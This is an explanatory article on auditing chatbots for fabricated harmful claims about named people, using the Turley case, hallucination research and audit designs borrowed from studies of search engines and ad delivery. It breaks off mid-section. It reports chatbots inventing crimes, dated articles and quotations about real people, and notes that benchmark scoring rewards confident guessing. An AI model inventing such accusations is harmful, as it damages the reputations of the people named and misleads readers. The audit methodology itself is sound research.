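# Auditing what AI models say about real, named people

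## False claims about real people, and what an audit is

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and search tools that answer in prose such as Google's AI Overviews, write about named people on request. They sometimes state as fact that a person committed a crime, an abuse or a fraud that never happened. A fabricated harmful claim is a false statement of fact about an identifiable person. No source supports it, and it would damage the person's reputation if readers believed it. Researchers can audit a product to find out how often it makes such claims and about whom. An audit is a planned test from outside the system. The auditor sends chosen inputs, records the outputs and uses them to estimate how the system behaves. Researchers first developed these methods to study search engines and online advertising.

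### The Turley case

The best-known early example of a chatbot making false claims about a real person dates from the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. Eugene Volokh, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, was studying who is responsible when chatbots produce false statements. He asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors had been a problem at American law schools, and requested at least five examples with quotations from newspaper articles. One of the five examples it returned concerned Jonathan Turley, a law professor and regular media commentator. It placed him at Georgetown University Law Center and stated that a former student had accused him of making sexual comments and trying to touch her on a law school trip to Alaska. It included a quotation attributed to a Washington Post article dated March 21, 2018.

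Almost none of this was true. In *Defamed by ChatGPT*, Turley (2023) wrote that he had never taught at Georgetown (he teaches at George Washington University), had never taken students on a trip in 35 years of teaching, and had never been accused of harassment. The newspaper searched for the article attributed to it and found none. According to The Washington Post's *ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts* (2023), the only piece from that month that mentioned Turley had him discussing a former student, the lawyer Michael Avenatti. Volokh also checked the other examples and concluded that three of the five appeared to be false.

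Volokh asked the model for a minimum number of offenders but named nobody, and the model produced Turley's name. The invented details (a school, a year, a quotation, a dated article) are ones that readers would normally take as signs of careful reporting.

The newspaper's reporters then put Volokh's exact question to the free version of ChatGPT and to Microsoft's Bing, which ran on OpenAI's newer GPT-4 model. ChatGPT declined to answer. Bing repeated the accusation and cited, among its sources, an opinion piece in which Turley described being falsely accused by ChatGPT.

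Turley did not sue, and in *Ghosted by ChatGPT* (2024) he wrote that OpenAI had never contacted him. By then ChatGPT returned an error message whenever a user asked about him. 404 Media reported the same error for his name and that of another law professor, Jonathan Zittrain. Turley thinks the company dealt with the false story by removing him. An auditor who tested his name that month would have recorded no false accusations, but would not have learned what the model could still produce without the block.

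Newer models behave differently. The developers of Apertus, an open Swiss language model, tested it before release for what they call private person defamation. They tried to make it accept a lawsuit that does not exist, and checked whether it would write partly wrong biographies of private people. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the vast majority of attempts ended in refusal and that the models almost always rejected the invented lawsuit, except in the one low-resource language tested (a language with little training text). Results also varied considerably by name and language. If other current products are similar, the false claims an audit looks for today are rarer and less evenly spread than those Volokh encountered.

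### How a language model writes an answer

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Starting from the prompt, which is the text the user sends, it computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could follow, draws one, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure until the answer is complete. This procedure does not require the model to look up facts. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) point out that such models do not generally copy from any particular work, so their false statements read just like their true ones and can even include quotations attributed to reputable newspapers.

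The drawing step is the main reason the same question can get different answers. Suppose that at some point in a short biography, the model gives a 98 percent probability to continuing with the person's publications and 2 percent to continuing with an accusation. On average, one user in fifty will get the start of an accusation, and the words after it have to fit what is already written. An operator can set the "temperature" to zero so that the model always takes the most probable token, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that answers from commercial interfaces vary even then.

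Answers also vary for reasons other than chance. *AI Gossip* (Krueger and Osler, 2025) describes the memory features of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which adapt answers to a user's earlier conversations, so two people can type the same question and get different answers. Many products also use retrieval, which means they search the web or a set of documents while answering, so the answer also depends on what the search returns.

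### Why models guess

"Guess" here means producing a statistically plausible continuation where the training text offers no firm fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates (3 July, 15 June and 1 January), all wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

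Their explanation has two parts, one for each stage of training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing valid statements with the easier job of sorting statements into valid ones and errors, and prove that a model which sorts badly must also write badly:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv is the share of statements it misclassifies in a test that is half valid statements and half random errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of plausible statements that are valid and erroneous, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. For birthdays the two subtracted terms are small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern in the data helps to tell them apart. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly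 once in the training text, one should therefore expect the pretrained model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

The theorem applies only partly to accusations. Everyone has a birthday, but most people have never faced a criminal charge, so a model that left crime out of every biography would nearly always be right. The theorem explains why models invent details about people on whom they have little text, but it does not predict how often the invented detail will be a crime. That presumably depends a good deal on the question, and Volokh asked for offenders.

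The second part concerns what happens after pretraining, when developers refine the model and compare it with others on tests. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average than abstaining, which means declining to answer or admitting not to know. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a companion to the paper, illustrates this with two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24 percent of the questions right and 75 percent wrong, and abstained on 1 percent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and abstained on 52 percent. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers ranks the older model first, although it made almost three times as many errors. The newer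 model was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered. OpenAI proposes that the main tests penalise confident errors more heavily than abstentions.

The people at greatest risk of false claims may be those with a thin public record, rather than those with none. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default. A name the model has seen often, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates internal features that switch this default off. An unknown name, such as "Michael Batkin", leaves it on. When the researchers switched it off by hand, the model consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess. The same error can happen without intervention when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. This evidence comes from one small model and a handful of names.

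Models seem to make fewer errors about very famous people. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested recent models on questions about scientists. One GPT setting erred on 10.87 percent of questions in general and on 5.11 percent of those where a candidate answer was among the most famous 1 percent. For a DeepSeek setting, the figures were 38.36 and 27.80 percent. The errors were about science careers and were not accusations.

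### Routes to a false accusation

Published cases show several ways in which a false accusation comes about.

- The model guesses about a person on whom it has little text. ChatGPT 3.5 stated that a court had found Mark Lemley liable for misappropriating trade secrets, perhaps, as Henderson and colleagues suggest, because he writes academic articles on trade secrets.
- It mixes up people who share a name and attaches a true statement about one to the other. Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, cite the case of Jeffery Battle, an aerospace expert whose namesake is a convicted terrorist.
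- It turns a reporter or witness into the culprit, as with the Australian mayor Brian Hood, who had exposed a bribery scandal, and the German court reporter Martin Bernklau.
- It misreads a page that the search step retrieved. Bing did this with Turley's own article, and James Keene, whose suit against Google is the subject of Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), alleges that AI Overviews credited Wikipedia with a life sentence the article did not mention.
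- It repeats a falsehood that somebody had already put online.

Repeating an existing falsehood is a different failure from fabrication. When a model repeats a falsehood, correcting the source might fix the answer. Fabricated claims have no source to correct, and because pretraining produces errors even from error-free text, cleaning up the web would not stop them. The two failures can be hard to tell apart in practice. Turley's article, for example, contained the accusation word for word but presented it as untrue, so it does not support what Bing wrote.

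### Why collected incidents give no rate

Counting such cases doesn't give the rate of false accusations. Calculating a rate also requires the number of times people asked about someone and nothing bad came back, which nobody outside the companies has. Ten known false accusations could have come from ten thousand answers or ten billion. In the Turley case, three of the five examples were false, but that is the share of false items in a single answer to a single question about misconduct. It can't be used to estimate the chance that a question about a given law professor will produce an accusation.

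The numerator, the number of known false accusations, is also unreliable. A false accusation enters the record only if someone sees it, recognises it as false and makes it public, and the person it concerns is usually not present when the model answers. Turley found out because Volokh emailed him. The people who check are not representative. Lemley is a law professor who writes about AI liability, and Lin (2023), in *Errors From ChatGPT*, tested the program on his own name and wrote up the errors for Lawfare. Others can afford a lawsuit or have a public following, like the activist Robby Starbuck. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses his case against Google. If a chatbot invents a conviction for a nurse or a bus driver, that person may never hear of it. The record therefore misses an unknown number of cases and overstates the share that concerns professors, journalists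 and politicians, so it can't be used to rank groups by risk either.

Incident reports also tend not to record the test conditions accurately. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models*, Volokh first attributed a set of invented felony pleas to GPT-4, then corrected himself because he had been using version 3.5. Incidents still establish that a failure is possible and roughly how it happens, which helps an auditor decide what to test for.

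### What an audit does instead

An audit provides the missing denominator, the total number of answers, because the auditor chooses every question and keeps every answer, including the harmless ones. For law professors like Turley, an auditor could draw 300 names at random from law school staff lists, ask the same product the same question about each person several times, and count the false answers. The result would be a rate for law professors that applies to that question, product and month.

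*Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review, defines an algorithm audit as "an empirical study investigating a public algorithmic system for potential problematic behavior". It also quotes an earlier definition by Raji and Buolamwini, which refers to outcomes from a fixed algorithm or defined model. A chatbot that searches the web and changes without notice does not fit the earlier definition well, which is one reason to collect answers quickly and date them. According to *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (2022), outside auditors can only interact with a system as ordinary users do, so they send requests, collect the answers and publish an analysis. Outside auditors cannot see what real users ask, so the rate of false claims they find matches everyday risk only as far as their questions resemble everyday ones.

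For false claims about people, those three actions expand into a longer sequence:

1. Define which statements count as fabricated harmful claims, and whether to report the share of answers that contain one or the share of people who receive at least one.
2. Draw the subjects from a list settled beforehand, so that nobody gets in because a chatbot has already accused them.
3. Fix the wording of the prompts and choose the products, noting the version, the date, the settings and whether retrieval was on.
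4. Decide how many names to test and how often to repeat each question, then collect and store every answer, abstentions and error messages included.
5. Check each accusation against sources, and establish whether it is false, whether it is harmful and whom it is about.
6. Calculate the rates with their margins of error, and only then compare demographic groups or occupations.
7. Publish the method and the results in enough detail for someone else to run the test again, without spreading the false accusations further.

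## Methods taken from audits of search engines and online advertising

In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit study to detect racial discrimination in housing. Social scientists later sent employers matching job applications under different names. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed auditing search engines and other online platforms in the same way. It noted that housing audits estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords, none of whom mattered much individually, while an audit of Google examines Google alone and usually needs software built for that one product. This difference also holds for chatbots.

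### Five audit designs

Sandvig and colleagues described five designs, and each has some counterpart for chatbots.

- In a code audit, researchers read the program itself. US regulators gave the public access to the ranking rules of airline reservation systems in 1984, after American Airlines had favoured its own flights. Reading code often settles little, however. Reddit published part of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed about what it did. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is an open model, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download. Nobody can read an accusation off the weights, so researchers still have to run the model. If the developer has also published the training text, they can search it to see whether an accusation was already there.
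- In a noninvasive user audit, researchers ask ordinary users what they saw, or collect their records. People misremember, and they avoid sensitive subjects. Donated chatbot conversations would show what users really ask about other people, which outside auditors otherwise have to guess. But few of them would mention any given person.
- In a scraping audit, a program sends many queries and stores what comes back. A journalist at The Atlantic counted 76,897 film categories on Netflix this way. With chatbots, the easiest route is the programming interface (API) that developers sell for automated use, although its answers can differ from those on the public website.
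- In a sock puppet audit, programs pose as users whose accounts differ in one chosen respect. An auditor could give two chatbot accounts different stored memories and ask both the same question. This involves deception, and in 2014 the authors thought it might break the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.
- In a crowdsourced audit, researchers recruit people to enter the queries. The authors considered this the most promising design, partly because the law seemed to treat a paid person more leniently than a script. With chatbots, recruits bring their own accounts, memories and locations. That makes the answers realistic but harder to compare.

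Scraping is enough to measure a rate, such as the share of answers about law professors that contain a false accusation. To find out what causes the accusations, the auditor has to change one thing, decide at random which queries get the change, and keep everything else the same. This is fairly easy with simulated users, but two recruited people always differ in more than one way.

### Sweeney's study of arrest advertisements

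*Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013) is the early study closest to the problem of false accusations. In 2012 Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor, searched for her own name on Google and saw an ad that read "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?", although she had no arrest record. The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sold access to public records. Searches for Kristen Sparrow and Jill Schneider brought up no such wording, even though the company's database listed arrests under both names. The study tested whether the race people associate with a name explained the difference.

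She needed first names that signal race and full names that belong to real people, because Google matched these advertisements to exact combinations of first and last name. For the first names, she combined lists from two earlier studies, which had used birth records from Massachusetts and California to find names given mostly to black or mostly to white babies. Adding Latanya and Latisha brought the total to 63. To find people with these names, she searched Google for a first name and a doctoral, medical, law or business degree, such as "Ebony PhD". She also searched PeekYou, a site that compiles profiles of people who are active online. This gave her 2,184 full names, 1,002 from the degree searches and 1,182 from PeekYou.

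To check that the first names indicated race, she looked at the profile photographs and could classify 1,428 of them. Where the first name was black-identifying, 88 percent showed a black person, and where it was white-identifying, 96 percent showed a white person. A few names were poor indicators of race. For example, only 48 percent of the people called Jamal appeared to be black.

Between 24 September and 23 October 2012, she searched for every full name once on google.com and once on reuters.com, a news site that carried ads supplied by Google. Before each search, she cleared the stored data that websites use to recognise returning visitors. Of the four largest advertisers, only Instant Checkmate mentioned arrests in its ad text.

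| Site | First name | Instant Checkmate advertisements | Suggesting an arrest | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Black-identifying | 488 | 291 | 60% |
| Reuters | White-identifying | 638 | 308 | 48% |
| Google | Black-identifying | 366 | 335 | 92% |
| Google | White-identifying | 66 | 53 | 80% |

She tested the gap with a chi-square test, which compares the observed counts (O) with those one would expect (E) if the first name made no difference:

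χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

On Reuters, 599 of the 1,126 advertisements suggested an arrest. If names made no difference, about 260 of the 488 advertisements shown for black-identifying names would have suggested one, but 291 did. A chi-squared test on these counts gives χ² = 14.32, and chance alone would produce a value this large less than once in a thousand times. For Google the value is 7.71, which chance would produce less than once in a hundred times.

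The percentages in the table exclude names for which Instant Checkmate showed no advertisement. Sweeney searched for 835 black-identifying and 1,349 white-identifying names. As shares of all names searched, the Reuters figures are 35 and 23 percent, a larger relative gap than in the table. Chatbot auditors also have to decide whether to count answers in which the model declines to discuss the person. The share of false accusations among all answers can be quite different from the share among answers that say something about the person.

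The two groups also differed in prominence. PeekYou scores people by their presence on the web, and the average score was 4.4 for black-identifying names and 6.5 for white-identifying ones. The gap still appears among the professionals she found through degree searches, at 63 against 47 percent. Among the PeekYou names it was 57 against 51 percent, a difference small enough to be chance.

The test also has a weakness, because it treats the advertisements as independent when those for people with the same first name tended to be similar. The arrest wording appeared in 86 percent of the advertisements for people called DeShawn and 23 percent of those for people called Jill. It also appeared in 81 percent of those for Dustin, a white-identifying name, but only 25 percent of those for Imani, a black-identifying name. Because the wording depended so much on the first name, the 1,126 advertisements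 carry less information than 1,126 independent ones would.

Sweeney could see which names got which advertisement, but not why, because several explanations would produce the same results when viewed from outside. Instant Checkmate gave Google several versions of its text, and Google's system learned to show the version that drew the most clicks. The company may have supplied the arrest wording more often for black-identifying names, or it may have supplied the same versions for everyone and users clicked on the arrest version more often when the name sounded black. Google's practice of storing recently used advertisements for faster delivery could also have played a part. Instant Checkmate's representatives told her they had assigned text by groups of last names, not first names. According to Privacy International's *Embedded racism determines online advertising placement*, both companies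 denied racial profiling.

Her list happened to contain 62 full names twice. On Reuters, the repeated search brought up a different advertisement for 37 of them, the same one for 7 and none for 18. One search per name may be enough to compare groups of several hundred people, but it is weak evidence of which advertisements any one person's name usually brings up.

### Separating an effect from noise

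Search results change even when nothing about the user does. The company updates its index, its data centres fall out of step, and it tries out variations on some visitors. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, wanted to know how much of the variation between users was personalisation, meaning results adjusted to the individual. They solved the problem by running one condition twice. To test the effect of gender they created four accounts: one male, one female, one "other", and a second female account identical to the first. All four sent the same query at the same moment. Any difference between the two female accounts had to be noise, so only differences beyond that level counted:

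personalisation = P(test account differs from control) − P(control differs from its duplicate)

They used the same subtraction for real people. They recruited 200 Google users and 100 Bing users, and whenever one of them sent a query, two newly created accounts sent it too. The users' results differed from a new account's more often than the two new accounts' results differed from each other, by 11.7 percentage points on Google and 15.8 on Bing. Of the features the researchers then varied one at a time, including gender, age and search history, only location and being logged in had a measurable effect. They ran the experiments in 2012 and 2013 and warn that the findings may hold only for that period.

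A chatbot audit needs the duplicate account even more. If a question about someone draws an accusation in 2 percent of answers, then about 4 percent of the time (2 × 0.02 × 0.98) one of two identical accounts will get the accusation and the other won't. An auditor who asks once logged in and once logged out, and sees an accusation in only one answer, has therefore learned almost nothing about the effect of logging in.

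Hannák and colleagues also found that one search could affect the next. Someone who searched for "hawaii" and then for the clothing shop "urban outfitters" got results about the shop's branches in Hawaii. The effect wore off after ten minutes, so they waited eleven minutes between queries. Waiting does not help with a chatbot, because earlier messages stay in the prompt for as long as the conversation lasts. The auditor has to open a new conversation for each question and switch off any memory that carries over between conversations.

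Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) added random assignment in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*. Their tool, AdFisher, opened a fresh browser for each simulated user, or agent, and randomly assigned each agent to a group. In one experiment, half the agents set their gender to female on Google's Ad Settings page and half to male. All visited 100 employment websites and then collected the advertisements Google showed them on the Times of India site. The researchers could run only ten agents at once, and advertisements change over time, so they ran 100 blocks of ten and compared agents only within a block.

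They analysed the results with a permutation test. If the gender setting has no effect, the labels "male" and "female" are arbitrary, and shuffling them should often produce a gap as large as the real one. A block of ten agents can be split into two fives in 252 ways, so several blocks together can allow billions of shuffles. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. To measure the gap, AdFisher trained a program on the advertisements of 900 agents to guess an agent's group, then tested it on the other 100. It guessed correctly 93 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. After a million shuffles and a correction for having run several experiments, the p-value was below 0.00005. The clearest sign of a male agent was a pair of advertisements for a career coaching service that promised jobs paying over $200,000. Google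 showed them 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group.

The permutation test does not require independent observations, so it suits audits of advertising, where all the agents draw on the same advertisers' budgets. It also suits audits of chatbots, because answers about the same person tend to resemble each other. An auditor comparing two groups of people can shuffle people between the groups, keeping each person's answers together, instead of shuffling single answers.

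When Datta and colleagues repeated the experiment in July, two months later, the coaching advertisements appeared only 48 times, down from 2,170. All 48 went to male agents, but that was too few to be statistically significant. Of the five experiments on gender, only the original one gave a significant difference. One of the other four was also run in May, but its agents skipped the employment websites. Datta and colleagues also stress that a test of this kind can show that an effect exists but can't prove that there is none. The same limit applies to a chatbot audit that finds no false accusations.

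### Finding the cause, and finding a benchmark

Like Sweeney, Datta and colleagues could not say whether Google or the advertiser was responsible. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) studied ad delivery from the advertiser's side, where researchers can know exactly what the platform was told to do. They showed that Facebook delivered advertisements unevenly across demographic groups even when the advertiser had chosen a very inclusive audience. The advertiser's budget, the content of the advertisement and Facebook's own predictions about who would find it relevant each contributed to the skew. An auditor can gain similar control over a chatbot by choosing the web pages it reads before it answers.

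In 2015, Matthew Kay, Cynthia Matuszek and Sean Munson compared the share of women in Google's image results for an occupation with an outside benchmark, the share in US employment statistics. They found that the images underrepresented women somewhat. Without the statistics, an auditor who sees few women among the pictures of surgeons can't tell whether the results underrepresent women or match the profession. An audit of fabricated accusations doesn't need such statistics, because the correct number is zero for every group.

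Search suggestions, the phrases that a search engine offers to complete a half-typed query, come closer to what chatbots do. Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studies algorithms and journalism, examined them in 2013 and pointed out that some link a name to wrongdoing before the user has asked about any. Malte Bonart and colleagues later collected the suggestions that several search engines gave for German politicians' names over a period of months. They compared the suggestions by the politicians' gender, age and party, and found a small difference by gender. Like a chatbot's accusation, a suggestion can damage someone without the reader opening a page. But suggestions are only a few words long, and an auditor can collect every one for a name and sort them by topic.

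### From result lists to written answers

A search engine returns pages that already exist, so an auditor can identify each page by its URL and compare two lists by counting. Hannák and colleagues used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of results two lists share by the number of distinct results across both. Two lists of ten that share seven results score 7/13, or 0.54. No such count works for chatbot answers, because two biographies can make the same accusation without sharing a sentence, and two that match almost word for word can disagree on whether the person was convicted or acquitted.

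Sorting answers by keyword fails for similar reasons. On Reuters, Instant Checkmate used 18 templates, eight of which contained the word "arrest", so Sweeney could classify an advertisement by looking for that word. A chatbot's answer about a defence lawyer may mention arrests without accusing the lawyer of anything, while an answer that says someone "left the charity after money went missing" makes an accusation without using any obvious keyword. A person or another model has to read each answer, pick out the claims about the person named and check them against sources. For 300 people, three products and ten repetitions, that means 9,000 answers. Existing lists are still useful in one case, when a chatbot searches the web and shows its sources. The auditor can then record those sources and see whether an accusation came from a page or appeared only in the answer.

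The controls carry over much better. Asking the same question from two identical accounts still measures noise, and asking about everyone in the same period keeps changes in the product from distorting the comparison. Where simultaneous queries are impractical, random order helps. If an auditor asks about all the law professors on Monday and all the nurses on Friday, the effect of an update on Wednesday will look like a difference between professions. Random assignment only partly carries over. Datta and colleagues could assign gender at random because it was a setting on a page. An auditor who studies real people can randomise the wording, the account and the order of the questions, but not the subject's gender or job.

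### How recent audits adapt the designs

Kuznetsova, Makhortykh and colleagues (2023), in *In Generative AI We Trust*, applied several of these precautions to tests of ChatGPT and Bing Chat. They took 25 statements on subjects such as climate change and the Holocaust, attributed each to four different sources or to none, and asked about them in English, Russian and Ukrainian, which made 375 prompts for each chatbot. They started a new chat or refreshed the page for every prompt, kept the location constant, used the public websites rather than an API, and finished within a week. Researchers classified all 750 answers by hand with a written codebook. ChatGPT judged 72 percent of the statements correctly and Bing Chat 67 percent.

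Each chatbot answered each prompt only once, so the design has no equivalent of the duplicate account. Averages over hundreds of prompts can still be reliable, but a difference on a single statement may be due to chance. The answers were also easier to mark than a biography, because the researchers knew beforehand whether each statement was true. When a chatbot writes freely about a person, the auditor doesn't know in advance what claims it will make.

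In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) studied when Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini refuse to answer by asking them about the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections in ten languages. To find what triggers a refusal, they swapped one element of a prompt, such as "EU election" for "US election", and sent each version several times. Automated scripts kept the internet address and browser settings the same. In Copilot they found signs of a separate layer that blocks an answer regardless of what the underlying model would have written. ChatGPT's error message for Jonathan Turley's name had the same effect, so an audit of named people has to count refusals separately from harmless answers.

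The most thorough adaptation so far is TRACE, a software package that Hagar (2026) built for auditing AI agents and describes in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*. An agent is a model that can take actions such as searching the web. The software around it, known as the harness, supplies its tools, instructions and memory. TRACE changes one of these parts at a time. It runs each condition repeatedly, which Hagar compares to the identical control accounts in search audits, and it can randomize the order of the runs in case the provider changes the model midway. It can also feed the agent search results fixed in advance, which lets an auditor separate what the search engine found from what the model did with it. Sweeney could not separate Google's role from its advertiser's in this way.

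Hagar tested the package on six models with questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, in 3,000 trials with the search results held constant. A stored memory that the user prefers a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources cited. A memory that the user distrusts mainstream media raised citations by 6.3 points for sources that present misinformation or conspiracy claims, though this effect varied a good deal between models.

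This experiment counts citations, which does not require verifying anyone's biography, so it avoids the most laborious part of an audit of false accusations. It also ran in a harness that the researcher controls. An auditor could use the same set-up to test whether a misleading headline in the search results makes a model accuse someone, but the resulting rate would not apply to ChatGPT or Gemini, because outsiders can only partly see their instructions and memory systems.

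## Defining the claim to count and the rate to report

Before collecting any answers, an auditor has to decide which statements to count and what to divide the total by. Either choice can change the published figure severalfold for the same chatbot. Auditors who wait until they have read the answers to decide may unintentionally settle on the more striking number.

### Five questions about each statement

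The definition of a fabricated harmful claim consists of five yes-or-no questions. A person or another model labels each statement in the audited model's answers by going through the questions in order and stopping at the first "no".

1. Does the statement concern an identifiable living person? "David Jones, a teacher" fits hundreds of people, but the prompt usually narrows it down.
2. Is it a statement of fact? Evidence can settle whether a court convicted a surgeon of fraud. It can't settle whether she is "a dreadful surgeon", which is an opinion.
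3. Would it damage the person's reputation if readers believed it?
4. Is it false?
5. Does it lack any source that supports it?

The first three questions need only the prompt and the answer, while the last two need research. Most sentences in a biography are harmless, so asking whether a sentence is damaging before checking whether it is false saves a lot of work.

The fourth question sometimes has no clear answer. For example, nobody can search every court's records for a nurse with a common name. The auditor can label claims that can't be checked "unverified" and publish the rate with and without them.

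The fifth question separates fabrication from repetition. If a website had already published the falsehood, the auditor records it as repeated and leaves it out of the main count. A page that mentions an accusation only to deny it, as Jonathan Turley's article did, does not support the accusation. A true report about someone else with the same name doesn't support it either, so accusations that come from confusing the two people also pass all five questions. It helps to mark these errors separately because they have a different cause.

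### Comparison with the law

German researchers have used a similar sequence to label tweets. One 2026 task in GermEval, a series of competitions in the automatic analysis of German text, was to find tweets that may break sections 185 to 187 of Germany's criminal code, on insult and defamation. Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026), in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, describe the six labelling decisions, which Frederike Zufall and colleagues worked out in 2019. The labeller first decides whether the tweet targets a living person or a specific group, then whether it is disparaging, then whether it makes a factual claim or a value judgment.

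Factual claims are not assessed further, because a court would need evidence of whether they are true, and the text of a tweet can't supply it. Value judgments require three more decisions. An abusive insult, which breaks a taboo and serves only to defame, is punishable. If a statement is not an abusive insult, it is usually not punishable when it contributes to a topic of public interest, but usually punishable when it is abusive criticism, which aims mainly to offend.

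An audit of chatbots does the reverse, dropping the opinions and investigating the facts. Labels from the GermEval task therefore can't show whether a program is good at finding invented convictions, but the experience of using them is still helpful. Zufall's team found that laypeople with suitable instructions applied the sequence fairly reliably. They interpreted "disparaging statement" more leniently than the expert did, however, so an auditor's instructions should include plenty of examples. When Gnadt and colleagues had to turn undecided cases into a yes or a no, they chose "not punishable", following the rule that doubt favours the accused. They add that the opposite choice would be defensible for a tool that only flags posts for human review.

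Defamation law in the United States and England is closer to the five questions, but it also covers matters that an audit should ignore.

| | Audit | US defamation law | English defamation law | GermEval sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose reputation | A living person's | A living person's or an organisation's | A living person's or an organisation's | A living person's, a specific group's or a body's, such as a government |
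| Opinions | Do not count | Generally protected | Honest opinion is a defence | The only statements that can end up as punishable |
| Truth | The auditor checks it | The claimant usually has to prove falsity | The defendant has to prove truth | Outside the sequence |
| Harm | Damaging if believed | Damaging, sometimes with proof of loss | Serious harm, actual or likely | Could lower social standing |
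| Repeating someone else's falsehood | Recorded separately | Can bring liability | Can bring liability | Outside the sequence |
| Fault | Irrelevant | At least negligence | Not required | Outside the sequence |

In the United States, public figures must also prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. An audit should apply the same standard to public figures and everyone else, because it measures what the chatbot wrote, not what the company knew. It should also count a false accusation that no one believed. One of the cases that Binns and Edwards list is that of Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia. In 2023 ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had embezzled money. Walters sued, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had not taken the claim as fact and partly because Walters had not shown negligence.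 An auditor should still count the answer, because another reader might have believed it.

For the same reasons, the count is not limited to answers that led to successful lawsuits. In some countries, it is unclear whether the company behind a chatbot is the publisher of its answers. In 2009 an English judge held that Google was not the publisher of automatically generated search snippets that linked a training business with the word "scam". Binns and Edwards consider that a questionable precedent, partly because the Court of Appeal later held that Google could become the publisher of blog posts it hosted once someone had notified it. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general legal principles, including those on compensation for harm, can deal with generative AI without new statutes. An auditor can report the share of answers that meet the five conditions, say 0.3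 percent, before courts settle these questions, because that rate describes the product regardless of who is liable.

### A scale of severity

An invented murder conviction and an invented reprimand both pass the five questions. A single total would hide the difference in severity, so the auditor should also rate how serious each claim is.

| Level | Invented example | In the main count? |
|---|---|---|
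| Serious crime | "He served four years in prison for child abuse." | Yes |
| Professional misconduct | "She lost her nursing licence for falsifying patient records." | Yes |
| Stigmatising private fact | "He spent two years in treatment for heroin addiction." | Yes |
| Minor error | A wrong birthday, university or prize | No, but worth recording |

The order of the middle two levels is debatable, because an invented addiction may hurt a childminder more than an invented reprimand would. If the count at each level is published, nobody has to decide how many false addictions equal one false conviction. The level can also depend on the person, since owning shares in a tobacco company is unremarkable for a fund manager but damaging for the head of a cancer charity.

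Reuben Binns's experience is a borderline case. A clickbait website quoted him on whether an AI-generated Hagrid might replace the actor Robbie Coltrane in future Harry Potter films. Binns did not recall speaking to the site, which also gave his university as Cambridge instead of Oxford. Binns and Edwards assume, without proof, that a language model wrote the quotation. The wrong university is clearly a minor error. The quotation is harder to classify because its content is harmless, but Binns and Edwards argue that appearing on such a site might lower an academic's reputation. The simplest rule is to judge the statement itself, which makes the quotation a minor error too. Otherwise its severity would depend on where someone later published the chatbot's text, which the auditor can't observe.

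### Hedges, insinuations and withdrawn claims

Chatbots often soften claims with "reportedly" or "according to some sources", but these phrases change little if no such report exists. "Former students have accused him of harassment" is a statement of fact, and it is false if nobody accused him. "He has denied the allegations" is also false if there were none. "I found no record of a conviction", however, contains no accusation. Statements like "he may have been involved in the fraud" fall in between and are harder to classify. A workable rule is to count them but mark them as hedged, so that readers who disagree can subtract them.

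An answer can also imply an accusation, as in "She resigned from the school a week before police began looking for the missing money." Binns and Edwards note that English courts assume a reasonable reader can recognize implied meanings. An auditor should assume the same. To avoid guesswork, two labellers can each write down the accusation they think a reader would take from the passage. If they write the same accusation, the auditor checks it like any other; otherwise, the auditor leaves the passage out of the main count.

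Sometimes a model makes an accusation and retracts it a few sentences later, for example because it had confused two people. If the answer plainly retracts that specific claim, it seems fair to leave the claim out of the main count but report it separately, because people who skim or copy a single sentence will miss the retraction. A standard warning that the chatbot can make mistakes is not a retraction. A correction made only after the user objects is part of the next answer, so the accusation in the first answer still counts. Working notes that a model produces before it answers count only if the product shows them to the user.

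### Three rates from the same answers

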